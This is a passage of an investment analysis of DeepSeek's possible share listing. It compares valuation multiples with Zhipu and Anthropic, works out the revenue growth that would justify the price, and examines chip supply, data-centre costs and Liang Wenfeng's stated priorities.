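Zhipu's Shanghai listing could test this before DeepSeek's. Zhipu plans to sell up to 38.8 million shares there for as much as 15 billion yuan, according to *Knowledge Atlas Eyes Shanghai's Nasdaq-Style STAR Market After Recent Hong Kong Listing* (2026). To raise the full amount, it would have to sell them all at about 387 yuan (HK$450) each, 25% more than the Hong Kong price on 4 December. At that price, Zhipu's multiple would rise from 12 to about 16, still far below 75.

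### The forecast of 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan

In September an unnamed capital-markets insider told 腾讯科技 that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan ($223–372 billion) once listed. The insider started from the pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan and multiplied it by three to five, but gave no revenue forecast or other reason for doing so.

At a run rate of $1 billion, the forecast valuation is 223 to 372 times revenue. Applying Zhipu's multiple at a market value of HK$1 trillion would value DeepSeek at only about 860 billion yuan. The table shows how much revenue DeepSeek would need to reach the forecast at more ordinary multiples.

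| Multiple of run rate | Run rate needed for 1.5 trillion yuan | Run rate needed for 2.5 trillion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 75, as in DeepSeek's second round | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| 12, as for Zhipu on 4 December | $18 billion | $30 billion |

DeepSeek could reach a run rate of $3 billion by a 2027 listing. Its sales through OpenRouter more than tripled between late September and late November, though these are a tiny part of its business. But investors would also have to keep paying 75 times revenue for a much larger company, and they cut Zhipu's multiple from 92 to 12 in less than five months.

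The outlet that published the forecast belongs to Tencent, which was already a DeepSeek shareholder. I see no sign that this influenced the article, but the estimate deserves little weight anyway because it is anonymous and has no stated method. The insider may have been thinking of how much technology shares tend to jump on their first day of trading in Shanghai.

### First days on the STAR Market

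Those jumps have been very large. The table gives four well-known chip companies' issue prices and first closing prices on the STAR Market.

| Company | Listed | Issue price (yuan) | First-day close (yuan) | First-day gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | July 2020 | 27.46 | 82.92 | 202% |
| Cambricon | July 2020 | 64.39 | 212.40 | 230% |
| Moore Threads | December 2025 | 114.28 | 600.50 | 425% |
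| MetaX | December 2025 | 104.66 | 829.90 | 693% |

The rise the insider forecasts, to between three and five times the starting value, would be normal in this group. However, the group's gains are measured from the issue price, which DeepSeek has not set. If its bank expects strong demand and sells the shares at a valuation of 1 trillion yuan, the price has less room to jump. The four companies also design or make chips, which China wants to stop buying from abroad. DeepSeek may attract similar enthusiasm, but the model developers listed in Hong Kong are a closer comparison.

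First-day gains often didn't last. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, saw its shares fall below 50 yuan in the spring of 2022, more than three quarters below their first-day close and more than a fifth below their issue price. They rose above 1,000 yuan in August 2025 as demand for Chinese AI chips grew. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, lost about half of its first-day value by 2022 but stayed above its issue price.

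New listings were also struggling in late 2026. Several recent listings on mainland exchanges were down by more than 40%, according to an 18 November headline that appeared alongside 第一财经's *港股开盘丨恒指跌0.34% MINIMAX-W涨近15%* (2026). One fell by the daily limit on its second day of trading. But first-day demand had not disappeared, as 微亿智造 opened 90% above its issue price when it listed in Hong Kong on 4 December.

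DeepSeek's second-round investors will probably have to keep their shares until late 2029. Buyers of Cambricon's shares lost most of their money in less than two years, so DeepSeek's investors could infer little about their eventual return from a high price in its first week.

DeepSeek's shares would also start trading under the conditions that helped Zhipu's shares rise and later fall. If DeepSeek sells only the minimum 10% of its shares, trading in those will set the price for the whole company while nearly all other shareholders have to wait to sell. The outside investors from the two private rounds would own about a fifth of DeepSeek after the listing, so the number of shares on the market could triple when their lock-ups end.

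### When the whole group is mispriced

Comparison is less reliable when the companies' share prices depend on each other. On 1 December Zhipu rose by as much as 11% after Anthropic jumped 16% overnight in New York, according to a headline on now財經, although Anthropic's share price does not affect how many tokens Zhipu sells. Zhipu and MiniMax also tend to move together. 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%* lists reports of both falling sharply on 25 November, rising by more than 10% the next day and gaining more than 20% on the 27th.

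Comparing DeepSeek's price with all three companies may therefore give an investor little more information than comparing it with one, because the same market mood may affect all three. If investors are too optimistic about language models in general, every listed developer will be overpriced, and an overpriced DeepSeek will look reasonable beside them. It is just as possible that after a crash the listed developers will be underpriced, and DeepSeek will look expensive even at a fair price. One expert interviewed said that the market still has no settled method for valuing these companies, so prices depend mostly on expectations.

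With a run rate of $1 billion, DeepSeek would be worth 860 billion yuan at Zhipu's multiple based on its June price, and 83 billion yuan based on its December price. The 500 billion yuan valuation lies between the two. Investors badly misjudged Zhipu's value on at least one of those dates, and the December price could be the wrong one.

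## How fast DeepSeek would have to grow to justify the price

Zhipu's share price moved too much in 2026 to show what DeepSeek is worth, but an investor can work out how much revenue would justify the price of DeepSeek's own shares. On fairly ordinary assumptions, DeepSeek would need revenue of about $29 billion a year by late 2031, which is 29 times the run rate Liang gave investors in September. Revenue would have to grow by about 96% a year for five years.

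### Working backwards from the price

The calculation needs three assumptions. The *required return* is the yearly gain investors demand for taking the risk. The *net margin* is the share of revenue left after every cost, including training, salaries and tax. The *profit multiple* is the company's value at the end of the period divided by its yearly profit.

Suppose investors want a return of 15% a year for five years, after which DeepSeek has a 25% net margin and trades at 25 times profit.

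1. Second-round investors bought at a post-money valuation of about $90 billion. Growing at 15% a year, that becomes $181 billion after five years (90 × 1.15⁵).
2. At 25 times profit, a company worth $181 billion has to earn about $7.2 billion a year.
3. At a 25% net margin, $7.2 billion of profit takes about $29 billion of revenue.
4. Going from $1 billion to $29 billion in five years takes growth of 96% a year, because 1.96 multiplied by itself five times is about 29.

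The other rows in the table change one assumption at a time, except for the last two, which change all three.

| Assumptions | Revenue needed in 2031 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% return, 25% margin, 25 times profit | $29 billion | 96% |
| Return of 10% | $23 billion | 88% |
| Return of 25% | $44 billion | 113% |
| Margin of 40% | $18 billion | 78% |
| Margin of 10% | $72 billion | 135% |
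| 35 times profit | $21 billion | 83% |
| 20 times profit | $36 billion | 105% |
| 10% return, 40% margin, 35 times profit | $10 billion | 60% |
| 25% return, 10% margin, 20 times profit | $137 billion | 168% |

The margin matters most because it is the hardest to predict. Large, profitable companies often trade at 20 to 35 times profit, but nobody knows how much a mature AI developer earns after paying to develop its next model. From January to July, DeepSeek lost about 1.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue.

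These figures don't account for new shares. If DeepSeek sells 10% of the company in its listing and later issues another 10% to raise money and pay staff, existing investors will own a smaller share. For them to earn 15% a year, the company would then have to be worth about $223 billion, and its revenue would have to grow 105% a year to reach $36 billion.

Growth also tends to slow as a company gets bigger, so a realistic path is steeper at the start. DeepSeek could reach $29 billion by growing to $4 billion in autumn 2027, $10 billion in 2028, $18 billion in 2029 and $24 billion in 2030. A run rate of $2 billion in autumn 2027 would match the 96% average, but DeepSeek would probably already be behind. However, the $1 billion figure dates from September. If revenue has since tripled, as DeepSeek's sales through OpenRouter have, the growth needed from here falls to 57% a year.

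### A company that grew faster

Anthropic made almost the same climb in about 15 months. Its run rate was $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. It grew by an average of about 25% a month, whereas DeepSeek needs less than 6%.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
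| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| July 2026 | Over $65 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion |

Anthropic's increase from $9 billion to $47 billion in about five months is well documented. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists both figures among the company's disclosures, and Anthropic (2026) announced the $47 billion figure when it raised money in May. The July figure comes from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and the last two come from TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

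Anthropic's accounts also support its run rates. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Four such quarters would bring in $67 billion, which is between the run rates for July and the end of September. InterCapital estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, so it sells to the same kind of buyer as DeepSeek's API.

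A sceptic can reply that Anthropic is the most successful company in the industry, and that investors in most of its competitors would have been wrong to expect the same growth. Zhipu has reached only $1.8 billion. Even Anthropic may not keep up its pace. The company warned in its filing that growth could slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

Anthropic also keeps its weights private and charges far more per token. At V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices, earning $29 billion a year would take roughly 6,400 trillion tokens a day, about 41 times the traffic on the cluster DeepSeek described in October. If the average price per token halved every year, usage would have to grow about 930-fold in five years. That is not a pessimistic assumption, since DeepSeek's revenue per token on OpenRouter fell by more than half in two months this autumn.

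DeepSeek's supporters can point out that it needs to do only about a third as well as Anthropic already has, and has until 2031 to do it. Its revenue has also grown from almost nothing this year without a sales force. Anthropic's example shows that businesses will spend tens of billions of dollars a year on language models, but it is less certain that they will spend that much on cheap ones.

### What Liang has said about demand

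The most detailed evidence on demand comes from a leaked transcript of a four-hour online meeting that Liang held with investors around the time of the first round. The transcript began circulating in July, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* relays a report that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused the second round, which, if true, suggests the transcript is authentic.

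One of the transcript's figures also matches accounts that leaked a month later. In the Chinese text from 金融界, Liang says DeepSeek sets API prices so that a server earns back its cost in ten months. Over a five-year life, the server brings in six times its cost, so the cost is 16.7% of revenue. In the accounts, the direct cost of API sales was 17.1% of revenue. Liang expected the sixfold return to fall to fourfold or threefold, which would lower the gross margin on API sales to 75% or 67%.

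A 70% gross margin is still high enough for the base case. With $29 billion of revenue, DeepSeek could spend about $13 billion a year on training, staff and tax and keep $7.2 billion as profit. The 25% net margin therefore depends on whether $13 billion a year is enough to stay competitive in 2031.

Liang's account of demand is less encouraging. He told investors that customers hardly react to price, so doubling it would almost double revenue, while cutting it further would add little use. The August price rise roughly fits this, but DeepSeek can't keep raising prices for five years while its competitors lower theirs. If Liang is right, revenue will also fall almost as fast as prices whenever competitors force DeepSeek to cut them.

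Growth would then have to come from new kinds of work for the models. Liang thought that business demand would rise quickly but remain limited with the present generation of AI, and that weak demand, rather than a shortage of computing power, would limit revenue. This conflicts with the reseller APIYI's explanation that DeepSeek raised prices because it was short of capacity. Both could be true at different times, since DeepSeek had far fewer customers when Liang spoke, before the summer.

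He may have been too cautious. In the transcript, he called a run rate of several hundred million dollars quite possible for this year, and by September he was reporting $1 billion. On OpenRouter, weekly use of V4.1-Flash more than doubled between early October and late November. If agents become reliable enough to take over much more office work, the limit he described will rise.

Competition is the other obstacle. Huang (2026) argues in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* that DeepSeek's newer models have not repeated R1's impact and that price cuts by OpenAI and Alibaba Cloud quickly narrowed its lead in value for money. Liang thinks developers differ only in cost and timing. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he rejects the idea that they can keep most of the profit from AI and predicts that the one with the lowest costs will earn only "a bit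 more".

He also expects most Chinese developers to give up, leaving three or four. If four survivors split the market equally and DeepSeek sold $29 billion a year, the market would total $116 billion a year. Anthropic alone already has sales at an annual rate of $81 billion, so a market that size is conceivable, especially if the Chinese companies also sell abroad.

### A founder with other priorities

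Investors knew before they bought in that revenue was not Liang's priority. Before the first funding round, he told them that DeepSeek would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keep publishing its models instead of chasing quick sales, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*.

In the transcript, he compares the chatbot and API businesses to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon. DeepSeek will take revenue that is easy to get, but it won't let that distract it from AGI. A few people look after the API, and there are no salespeople or customer service. That may be enough for developers who can sign up on a website, but companies spending more than $100,000 a year usually want a contract and someone to call when the service fails. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that each spend that much, TMTPost reports.

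Liang answers that research and sales don't compete, because DeepSeek can sell every model it trains on the way to AGI. Nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue growth came after V4's release, which supports his argument. DeepSeek also has a lot of room to increase revenue by hiring a sales team, charging for the chatbot or offering guaranteed service. Its second funding round left it with plenty of money to do these things, but only Liang can decide to do them.

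He also said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put all its effort into selling API access, which he thought could support a listed company. That is a modest claim, because a company worth $5 billion can be listed too. He added that $1 billion of revenue might cover all of DeepSeek's costs. That is about 6.7 billion yuan, but DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on infrastructure in the first seven months of the year. Liang may have excluded purchases of new equipment, or the budget may have grown after he raised more money.

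### Chips and the data center at Ulanqab

Chips are more likely to limit DeepSeek's research than its sales. The serving figures DeepSeek published in October imply up to $38 of revenue per chip per hour, or about $333,000 a year. At that rate, DeepSeek would need about 87,000 chips to reach $29 billion in annual sales, if customers paid for every token. It would need more if prices fell, though more efficient models would reduce the number.

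Training a very large model takes more. Liang estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro. He thought training one would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, not counting the experiments beforehand. At the time, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips, and most of those had only just arrived.

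US export controls restrict what DeepSeek can buy from Nvidia, and Huawei can't make enough to replace it. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newest. He expected the shortage of Huawei chips to last through 2028 but probably not for five years. ChinaTalk reports that he also mentioned being able to buy some "noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate on this point, that supply could end suddenly, and a listed company would have to explain the purchases to regulators.

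DeepSeek plans to ease the shortage mainly with a large data center in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometers from Beijing. Bloomberg's sources said the plan is for one gigawatt of computing capacity, partly in buildings DeepSeek owns and partly in leased ones, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). The first part would be running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. No Chinese company was operating a site that large in July, though American companies were planning sites of three and five gigawatts.

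Huxiu's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026) relays reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Ulanqab. At the reported price of more than 250,000 yuan each, they would cost over 40 billion yuan. That would still be only four fifths of the number of Huawei chips Liang thought necessary to train one model as large as the largest American ones.

The 160,000 chips may also be only the first batch. If each one uses two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, together they use about a third of a gigawatt. Filling the whole site would take 500,000 chips and cost about 125 billion yuan, unless DeepSeek leased much of the equipment.

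Running costs are large as well. Some data centers in the area pay 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour for delivered electricity, according to Huxiu. At that price, a full gigawatt used around the clock would cost 3.1 billion yuan ($470 million) a year, nearly half of DeepSeek's September run rate. Liang thought Huawei chips should be written off over three years at most, because they use too much power to be worth keeping longer. Writing off the first 160,000 over three years means a charge of about 13.3 billion yuan ($2 billion) a year, twice the run rate.

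Those costs are manageable if DeepSeek has work for the chips. Huxiu reports that AI chips in Chinese data centers are in use less than 30% of the time on average, which can cancel out the benefit of cheap power. DeepSeek can use spare chips for research, but research doesn't bring in revenue to cover the electricity.

### How long the money lasts

DeepSeek has raised about 150 billion yuan in its two rounds, and how long the money lasts depends mainly on how quickly it can buy chips. Liang told investors he would happily spend the whole first round within six months if he could find enough chips at a reasonable price. He thought spending even 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an excellent result for his purchasing department.

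An industry analyst cited by Global Times expects spending to rise several times over. The analyst believes DeepSeek is already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro. The analyst also expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion next year, and some to have about 10 trillion.

| Yearly spending on infrastructure | How long 150 billion yuan lasts |
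|---|---|
| 19 billion yuan, the pace of January to July 2026 | 8 years |
| 20 billion yuan, Liang's optimistic figure for 2026 | 7.5 years |
| 57 billion yuan, three times the January–July pace | 2.7 years |
| 94 billion yuan, five times the January–July pace | 1.6 years |

The table leaves out income from customers, which will help, and the company's other costs. At the 2026 pace, DeepSeek would not need the money from a listing for years. At three times that pace, it would have to raise more before the end of 2029, around when its second-round investors may first be able to sell. It would then need to show enough revenue to get a good price, whatever Liang's priorities are.

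Anthropic's spending plans give an idea of how expensive rapid growth can be. Its filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and it expects to pay about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). DeepSeek's two rounds raised about 5% of what Anthropic expects to pay by then. DeepSeek's models are much cheaper to run, and it doesn't need to match Anthropic's sales, but its models must be good enough that customers will still pay for them in 2031. More efficient training can make up for only part of the difference in chips.

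### Paying for something other than sales

Some buyers would consider this arithmetic irrelevant because they see the shares as a bet on AI far more capable than today's, with API revenue covering costs until it arrives. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* shows Liang openly encouraging that view. He thinks AI could eventually account for about 10% of the world economy. Revenue equal to just 0.1% of world output would exceed $100 billion a year, several times what the base case requires.

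The argument is hard to test because a large enough possible payoff can justify any price. But an investor can work out how likely success has to be. For the investor to earn 15% a year, DeepSeek's possible values in 2031, weighted by their probability, have to average $181 billion. Suppose DeepSeek is worth $34 billion if it fails to stand out, which is roughly its cash plus its value at Zhipu's December multiple. The chance of success then has to be about 7% if success makes DeepSeek worth $2.2 trillion, as Anthropic is now, or about 32% if success makes it worth $500 billion.

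A 7% chance doesn't seem absurd for one of the best AI laboratories in China, but a 32% chance is much harder to defend. The argument therefore depends on how much of the benefit DeepSeek could keep. Liang's own reasoning weakens the optimistic case, because it implies that publishing the weights of even a revolutionary model would limit what DeepSeek could charge for it. He told investors that open weights do no harm while DeepSeek charges about six times its costs, because other hosts are too inefficient to undercut it. But he conceded that if DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, a host whose costs were twenty times DeepSeek's could take the business.

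DeepSeek could keep a much better model private. Liang said only that its strongest models would probably be open, and investors may doubt that he would give away something worth a trillion dollars. Withholding the weights would be a sign that DeepSeek meant to keep more of the profit, though some of the researchers who joined because it publishes its work might leave.

Progress on *continual learning* would be the best technical evidence for the AGI argument. Liang uses the term for a model that can learn a job over a couple of months, as a new employee does, instead of needing every detail in its instructions. He considers it the next big step and admits that nobody has found a method that works. A DeepSeek model that clearly did this before its competitors' models would justify a much higher price, but another release that is mainly cheaper and somewhat better at coding would not. Departures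 of senior researchers would weaken the argument, since Liang calls a stable team the company's only essential interest.

Other buyers may be paying for a Chinese alternative to American technology. Chinese companies and government offices need models that Washington can't switch off, and the June order that made Anthropic suspend its newest models showed that the risk is real. DeepSeek is also helping Huawei by making DeepSeek's software run well on Huawei chips. Liang told investors that this work could end the belief that Chinese chips are too hard to use.

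A national role doesn't automatically bring in money. ChinaTalk notes that many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their own systems after R1 came out, but those that run the free weights pay DeepSeek nothing. Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba also offer Chinese models, so a ban on American ones would help them as well as DeepSeek. By Liang's account, DeepSeek got no special treatment from Huawei, which gave the big internet companies roughly ten times as many chips. He also told investors that the government wouldn't give him any money.

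Large paid contracts with state companies or a bigger share of Huawei's output would be good evidence that DeepSeek's national role is worth something to shareholders. A prospectus might show both. If it instead shows that state users mostly run the free weights, the role has real strategic value for China, but most of that value goes to people other than shareholders.

Scarcity may also explain part of the price. Huang cites a Financial Times report that a Hong Kong family office heard of chances to invest in DeepSeek through eight channels. An investor who buys because everyone else wants to is relying on selling later to someone who will pay more, and DeepSeek's long lock-ups make that difficult.
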